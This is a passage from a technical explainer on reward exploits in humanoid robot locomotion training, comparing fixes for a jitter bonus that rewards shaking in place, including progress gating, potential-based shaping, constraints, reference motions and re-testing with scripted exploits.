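| Active only under a command to move | 7.1 | 11.8 | 100.1 | 103.1 |
| Multiplied by forward progress | 6.0 | 1.8 | 99.7 | 102.4 |

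Removing the bonus is the best repair if the robot learns to walk without it. Without the bonus, though, the robot may go back to standing still, which was the original problem. Hopping would also still earn the same reward as walking.

A cap stops the bonus from growing once the joints move as much as they do in a walk. Shaking and walking then earn the same bonus, so no bonus weight can make shaking score higher than the finished walk. The weight at which shaking scores the same as an early attempt at walking rises from 0.044 to about 0.154. Above that weight, a policy that is just starting to learn still scores higher with a gentle tremble than by trying to walk.

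A cap on the total also lets a robot earn the whole bonus with its arms alone. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* scores each joint's smoothness separately, caps each score, and averages the scores within the legs and within the arm. With a jitter bonus built this way, a robot that shakes only four of its twelve joints would earn at most a third of the maximum.

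Fading lowers the weight as training proceeds. If the weight falls linearly from 0.1 to zero over 400 iterations, shaking earns more reward than the stumbling attempt until about iteration 223. By then the whole population may be shaking, and may continue to shake after the bonus is gone. Tying the fade to progress avoids an arbitrary schedule, but a run stuck in shaking would then keep its bonus indefinitely, so the schedule also needs a time limit.

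Researchers have used adaptive fading for other kinds of help. Choi and colleagues describe earlier work in which external forces supported a two-legged robot at first and disappeared as it learned the skill. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that adapts the weight of an effort penalty during gait training to reduce its conflict with the other goals. Neither tests a jitter bonus that fades.

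Gating turns on a reward term only under certain conditions. *FORGE* (2026) rewards a humanoid for full ground support when the commanded velocity is near zero, and *Gait-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Phase Curriculum for Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) uses different reward terms for running, walking and standing. Gating on the command is useful for terms that would otherwise reward the wrong gait. As the table shows, it doesn't prevent shaking when the robot is commanded to walk, because the robot still receives the bonus without following the command.

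The condition therefore has to depend on what the robot achieves. Suppose the code multiplies the bonus by v/c, where v is the robot's speed in the commanded direction and c is the commanded speed, and limits this ratio to between 0 and 1. A robot that shakes on the spot has v = 0, so its bonus is zero whatever the bonus's weight.

Limiting the factor at zero leaves a small loophole. A torso that rocks 2 cm forward and backward from its resting position twice a second reaches a peak forward speed of 0.25 m/s. Averaged over the cycle, with backward motion counted as zero, its speed is 0.08 m/s, so the robot still collects 8% of the bonus. Using the net distance covered in the last second closes the loophole, because the torso is back where it was a second earlier.

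The hop still outscores the walk because it also moves forward. Adding the single-foot-contact reward that stopped Digit from hopping, at a weight of 0.1, raises the walk's return to 109.7 and leaves the two-footed hop at 102.4. However, standing on one leg now returns 11.8, the same as shaking did originally, while the stumbling attempt returns 10.0. Also multiplying the contact reward by progress reduces the return to 1.8 for standing on one leg, 7.2 for the stumbling attempt, and 108.7 for the walk. A fast hop on one leg could still outscore the walk.

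### Potential-based terms on a humanoid

Converting the bonus to potential-based form keeps its guidance while removing the reward for repetition. Jeon and colleagues tested this on a simulated MIT Humanoid that learned to run, with its arms fixed and ten leg joints under the policy's control. They compared three rewards:

- a baseline for speed and turning, with penalties for torque, abrupt actions, joint limits and early termination;
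- the baseline plus direct rewards for an upright torso, a set torso height, and straight, symmetrical legs;
- the baseline plus the same three terms in potential-based form.

Jeon and colleagues tuned the weights by hand, trained ten policies with each reward, and scored all of them on the baseline reward alone. All three rewards led to similar performance within 1,000 iterations. The potential-based version learned slightly faster and finished with a slightly higher score, but they call the gain marginal. Its variance between runs was 0.946, compared with 1.905 for the direct terms and 2.025 for the baseline.

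The direct terms quickly approached their maximum, while the potential-based terms stayed centred on zero. With the direct height term, torso height averaged 0.596 m, close to the 0.60 m target. With the potential-based term, it averaged 0.639 m, so the robot was freer to depart from the target when that helped it run.

The main benefit of potential-based shaping was tolerance of badly chosen weights. Jeon and colleagues added one shaping term at a time and varied its weight from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. When the term was added directly, large weights led to policies that gained the bonus at the expense of the baseline reward, especially when the bonus was for an upright torso. The potential-based versions were much less sensitive to the weight. This would help an engineer who can't predict a safe weight for a bonus, even if training were no faster.

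The experiment does not strictly test the shaping theorem, because training with the usual discount inside the shaping term was unstable. Jeon and colleagues set that discount to 1 and kept 0.99 for the rest of the learning, which gave up the guarantee. A line of algebra shows how much they gave up:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The term in brackets is the exact potential-based reward, and the remainder is a direct reward at one-hundredth of the original weight. For the jitter bonus, an original weight of 0.1 would leave an effective direct weight of 0.001, and shaking would not outscore the early attempt until the original weight reached about 4.4. This assumes the code sets the potential to zero after a fall.

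Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a likely reason for the instability. With a positive potential and a discount of 0.99, an improvement of less than about 1% of the current potential produces a negative reward. A robot that straightens up over 100 steps, raising its potential steadily from 0.9 to 1.0, would receive a negative reward at every step.

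One proposed repair adds a constant to the potential, which shifts the reward for every ordinary step by b. The potential must still be zero when an episode ends, so the agent receives a compensating reward of b/(1 − γ) when it falls. If b is 0.1 and γ is 0.99, that reward is 10. The totals cancel over a whole episode, but an agent early in training may discover the reward for falling before it learns the value of staying up.

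Müller and Kudenko ran their tests on grid worlds, a cart that balances a pole and a car that climbs a hill. Jeon and colleagues' results come from one simulated robot and three posture terms, none of which rewarded shaking. A search found no repeat of their experiment on another humanoid.

### Limits instead of penalties

A weighted penalty lets the robot buy more of an unwanted behaviour with reward from elsewhere. Constrained learning instead maximises the reward while keeping a cost C below a limit b. A common method subtracts λ(C − b) from the objective and updates λ after each iteration:

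λ ← max(0, λ + β(C − b))

where β is a step size. The price λ rises while the robot exceeds the limit and falls once it complies.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ECO*, applied this to BRUCE, a 70 cm, 4.8 kg humanoid. They limited its motor energy and the asymmetry between its left and right actions. For comparison, they trained PPO with nine weights on an energy penalty. Low weights saved little energy, high weights caused frequent falls, and none gave a satisfactory trade-off. On the real robot, at about 0.12 m/s, the constrained policy used 1.75 watts, compared with 3.91 watts for PPO with an energy penalty.

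Huang and colleagues still had to tune the limits. They tried energy limits from 20 to 100 joules per episode and chose 60. But a limit in joules is easier to reason about than a weight of 0.03. The result also barely depended on the step size β. The robot walked unnaturally without the symmetry limit. When they added limits on foot clearance, foot speed at contact and self-collision, episodes became much shorter, and no algorithm met the self-collision limit.

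A limit can create a new exploit. If it applies to total energy per episode, a robot can meet it by falling early, because it then uses little energy. Limiting the average energy over the steps survived avoids this. Replacing the jitter bonus with a minimum amount of joint motion would also fail, since a robot can meet the minimum by shaking. The limit would have to require net displacement.

Termination is a stricter way to enforce a limit. Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, give each step a probability δ of ending the episode, which increases with the size of the violation. The policy maximises

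Σ γᵗrₜ ∏(1 − δₖ)

where the product runs over all earlier steps, so a violation costs the robot a share of its future reward. If shaking broke a limit and δ were 0.25, its return in the constructed example would drop from 11.8 to about 0.5. The penalty grows with what the robot stands to lose, so the engineer doesn't have to match it to the bonus. As with falls, this works only while future rewards are positive.

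The method sets separate limits for the upper and lower body of a Unitree G1 and begins to act at 70% of each limit. On the real robot, its upper-body commands changed at an average rate of 0.10 rad/s, against 0.25 rad/s for a policy trained with smoothness penalties. The lower-body rates were nearly the same, at 1.03 against 1.04 rad/s. In simulation, across three training seeds, both policies had a speed error of 0.30 m/s. When the method began to act at 50% of each limit, training collapsed, with more violations and a speed error of 0.40 m/s.

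The comparison also included an earlier termination method with one set of limits for the whole body. The policy trained with it exceeded the leg limits on 0.25% of steps and the stricter upper-body limit on 1.43%. Panchal and colleagues conclude that whole-body limits let the policy trade smoothness in one part of the body for reward in another. However, they had trained that policy with the looser leg limits on its arms too, which weakens the evidence for their conclusion.

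### Smoothness inside the policy

Another approach is to restrict the network so that similar observations produce similar actions. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) states the condition as

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖

where L limits how strongly the output can react to a change in the input. It divides each of the network's weight matrices by its largest singular value, the most the matrix can stretch any input. *DAMP* (2026) instead adds a training penalty on the squared gradient of the log-probability of an action with respect to the robot's state. Other methods, which *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) reviews, compare actions at consecutive moments or in artificially varied states.

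Smoothness penalties have had mixed results. In Panchal and colleagues' simulations, a gradient penalty lowered the rate of change of the leg commands from 11.99 to 8.75 rad/s, while a stronger penalty on action changes lowered it to 5.92. In *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026), which trained policies to imitate recorded motions, a gradient-penalised policy was less smooth than the alternatives. A large penalty on action changes slowed learning there and made a backflip fail.

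These methods suit a robot that trembles because its policy overreacts to sensor noise, but they don't remove the incentive created by a jitter bonus. The policy's inputs include joint angles and speeds, which change as the robot shakes, so even a smooth network can keep a slow shake going.

### Reference motions and stability conditions

Reference motions replace many style terms with examples of the desired gait. The simplest method rewards the policy for matching the reference joint angles at each moment. Adversarial motion priors are less strict. They train a second network to distinguish short stretches of the policy's motion from reference motion, and reward the policy when the network classifies its motion as reference. Choi and colleagues note that such priors have replaced hand-written terms and can produce energy-efficient gaits, but that the adversarial training can be unstable.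 *HWC-Loco* (2025) instead learns constraints from human motion data and maximises only the task rewards.

Xing and colleagues compared a motion prior with a reward of 21 tuned terms on the four-legged Go2 robot. At a commanded speed of 0.5 m/s in simulation, the speed error was 0.071 m/s with the prior and 0.091 m/s with the tuned reward. On the real robot, the policy trained with the prior shuffled its feet along the ground. The policy trained with the tuned reward walked stably but struck the ground hard. Differences between the simulator and the hardware still affected the gait, even with a good reference.

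A prior can also reward the wrong part of its data. If the reference set includes standing, a robot commanded to walk could get the full style reward by standing naturally. A reference motion the robot can't physically follow causes a different failure, as in Bora's leg-lift task.

*CLF-RL* (Li, Olkin and colleagues, 2025) adds a stability condition to reference tracking. It combines the tracking errors and their rates of change in a vector η and computes V = ηᵀPη, where P is a fixed matrix that makes V positive unless η is zero. V is a control Lyapunov function if some action can always make it shrink at a chosen rate λ. The reward is higher when V is small, and it includes a penalty when V̇ + λV is positive, meaning that the error isn't shrinking fast enough. Two robots with equal errors therefore receive different rewards if one is recovering and the other is getting worse.

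Li and colleagues trained a Unitree G1 with seven reward weights, using references from either a simple pendulum model or a full-body optimisation. With up to 3.55 kg in a backpack, the policy trained on the full-body references tracked its speed as well as it had without the load. The policy trained on a conventional hand-tuned reward drifted off the course under the heaviest load and hit a table. The full-body policy also walked a quarter of a mile outdoors without failing. Li and colleagues don't report how many training seeds they used, so part of the difference could be variation between runs.

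Olkin, Compton and Ames (2026) proved in *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning* that this kind of objective favours recovery. Let J be the lowest achievable discounted cost from a state, β the weight on V, and d the discount rate in continuous time. A controller that shrinks V at rate λ has a discounted cost of at most βV/(d + λ), so J can't exceed that. Under the optimal policy, J changes at a rate of d·J minus the current cost. The current cost is at least βV, and therefore at least (d + λ)J, so J shrinks at a rate of at least λ. The proof covers only the optimal policy near its target, and PPO may find a different policy.

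Li and colleagues tried two versions of the stability term, one that applies tanh to −(V̇ + λV) and one that clips the penalty between 0 and its maximum. They found that the tanh version could dominate the reward and that the clipped version was less sensitive to its weight. The tanh version also fails the loop test. Suppose V̇ is −2 for nine steps and +18 for one, and ignore the small λV part. The error returns to its starting value, but the tanh version adds 9 × 0.96 − 1 = 7.7 times its weight to the reward each cycle, while perfect tracking gets zero from it. The clipped version never adds reward, so it passes. This exploit follows from the formula, and there is no recorded case of it.

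Anyone who copies the clipped version should also check its sign. The 2025 formula lacks a minus sign that Olkin and colleagues include, so with a positive weight it would reward the robot for moving away from the reference.

Tests should also measure how much reward a robot gets for standing still. In Li and colleagues' reward, a standing robot whose tracking error stays within the assumed bound gets at least 37% of the tracking weight of 10, plus 6 if its supporting foot stays put. Even after the largest possible stability penalty of 2, it would get about 7.7 per step, compared with 16 for a perfect walk. Their policies did walk, but a policy that still falls often early in training might get more reward by standing still.

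### Tests in place of a weighted sum

*Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (Yu, Wu and Ke, AAAI 2026) replaces the weighted sum with tests of whole rollouts. Some tests are pass or fail, such as whether the torso stays above a set height. Others return a number that guides learning. To compare two rollouts, the method first counts passes, then looks at the tests that rollouts have rarely passed, and then at the numerical results. One network learns a score consistent with these comparisons, and a second divides that score among individual steps so that an ordinary algorithm can train on it.

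With SAC, the method matched or outperformed the benchmark's hand-written rewards across ten seeds on simulated walkers and other simple bodies. In the running task for a two-legged walker, the benchmark's reward produced a torso that was upright but too low, even though it weighted height more than uprightness. The test-driven policy met both requirements and ran as fast, but less steadily. With PPO, the method fell well short on some tasks, which matters because most humanoid training uses PPO. The main experiments did not include a humanoid.

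Pass-or-fail tests can also favor an exploit early in training. Suppose the tests are distance, alternating feet and no falls. A shaking robot passes only the last and a stumbling attempt passes none, so the method would rank shaking higher, just as the jitter bonus does. Requiring movement to pass the no-falls test would fix this. A test used in training can't also serve as the task measure.

### Agents that tune rewards

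AI agents can now carry out much of the repair loop. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (Khandelwal and Gupta, 2026), the AI model Claude edited rewards, launched runs and diagnosed failures for a four-legged robot, while a human set the general direction. Over more than 70 experiments, the agent reached a velocity error of 0.263, with 97% of episodes lasting until the time limit. Five further runs reproduced the result.

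The agent ported four reward terms from existing code, including terms for gait and symmetry. Its first penalties were so harsh that every episode of one run ended with the robot's body on the ground, and the agent then reduced them. It also traced repeated simulator freezes to terrain with boxes and stairs, which had made it hard to compare rewards.

Khandelwal and Gupta report that the reward rose about sixteenfold, but the agent had changed both the reward function and the type of policy, so the totals before and after aren't comparable. Survival could also be misleading, because one family of policies often lasted whole episodes by standing still and never advanced to harder terrain. An agent that optimised only survival might have kept those policies. The study is evidence that an agent can do the tuning, but it didn't compare the agent with a human engineer or test it on a humanoid.

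### When a patch moves the exploit

Penalising the shaking visible in the video can lead the robot to shake more slowly instead of walking. A joint that trembles by 0.02 radians at 12 Hz reaches a speed of about 1.5 rad/s. A swing of 0.12 radians at 2 Hz reaches the same speed with a sixth of the acceleration. If the bonus rewards joint speed and the patch penalises squared acceleration, the slower shake earns the same bonus with one thirty-sixth of the penalty. It also falls below the 5 Hz cutoff of the high-frequency measure, so the repair can appear to have worked while the robot still does not move forward.

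Penalising leg motion could move the shaking to the arms. A penalty on the symptom has to outweigh the bonus for every motion that can earn that bonus, including motions nobody has seen yet. Multiplying the bonus by net progress removes the bonus for all shaking on the spot. It is still worth penalising a tremble that would damage the motors, as long as the engineer has also removed the incentive for it.

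### The re-test

The task measure, its thresholds and the test conditions must stay the same before and after the repair. Totals under the old and new rewards aren't comparable, and even scoring both policies with the same reward may not distinguish their gaits, since Xing and colleagues' vibrating and trotting policies earned similar returns. Using the same reward is still useful for checking whether the repair harmed other goals, which is how Jeon and colleagues used their baseline.

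Before training again, the engineer reruns the scripted ranking with the new reward. The scripts should include the old exploit at several speeds and amplitudes, in the legs and in the arms, and any motion the repair might favour. The finished walk and the early stumbling attempt both have to score higher than all of these motions. Any new reward term also needs its own short run at ten times its weight.

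The engineer then keeps the old exploit as a permanent test, storing its script and some recorded rollouts and re-scoring them whenever someone changes a weight, a termination rule or the simulator. Re-scoring takes seconds and would expose the mistake if a colleague restored the original bonus a year later.

Training needs several seeds, because one clean run is weak evidence. If the old reward led to shaking in half of all runs, three clean runs would occur one time in eight even if the repair did nothing. If it led to shaking in a fifth of runs, three clean runs would occur about half the time, and it would take 14 clean runs to bring the chance below 5%. At half an hour each, 14 runs take seven hours on one graphics card. A few new runs with the old reward are also necessary as controls, since a software update, rather than the repair, may have removed the exploit.
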